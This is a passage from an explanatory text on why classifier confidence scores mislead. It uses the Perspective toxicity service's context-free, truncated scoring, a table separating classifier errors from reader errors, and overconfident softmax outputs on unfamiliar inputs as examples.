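Sometimes the network never receives the content that matters. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective scores a text without the surrounding conversation, so a slur gets the same score whether an attacker uses it or a member of the targeted group reclaims it. They also cite Talas and Hutchings, who found that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation did not mention. Two long comments that shared those characters would get the same score however differently they ended. A better classifier cannot fix either problem unless it receives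 more of the input.

### Errors of the classifier and errors of the reader

Whether the classifier or its reader has made the error depends on what the number was supposed to mean.

| Output | Classifier's error if | Reader's error if |
|---|---|---|
| A comment scores 0.95 for "toxic" | Fewer than 95 in 100 such comments are toxic | The probability is right, but the reader takes it as "very toxic" |
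| An image on which people split 60 to 40 gets 0.96 | The number should be the share of people | The number is the chance of matching the majority, and the reader assumes that people agree |
| An unfamiliar input gets 0.999 | The network should recognise unfamiliar inputs | The developer tested only familiar inputs, and the reader relies on that test elsewhere |
| Two different inputs both get 0.99 for one class | One of them clearly belongs to another class | Both belong to the class, and the reader expects the score to show how they differ |

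Treating the probability of a condition as a measure of how severe it is is most clearly the reader's error rather than the classifier's, because improving the classifier would not correct it. A better classifier of plus disease would give both mild and severe cases a confidence closer to 1.

Fault for a confident output is harder to assign when the input is unfamiliar. A classifier for cats and dogs has no correct label for an aeroplane, but its softmax probabilities must still sum to one. The developer can be at fault for providing no way to reject the picture, and the user for sending it. A photograph of an eye from a new camera does have a correct label, so a confident wrong label is the classifier's error even if nobody promised it would work with that camera.

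The metamers and the images from the invertible network are errors of the classifier wherever people can see that the object has changed.
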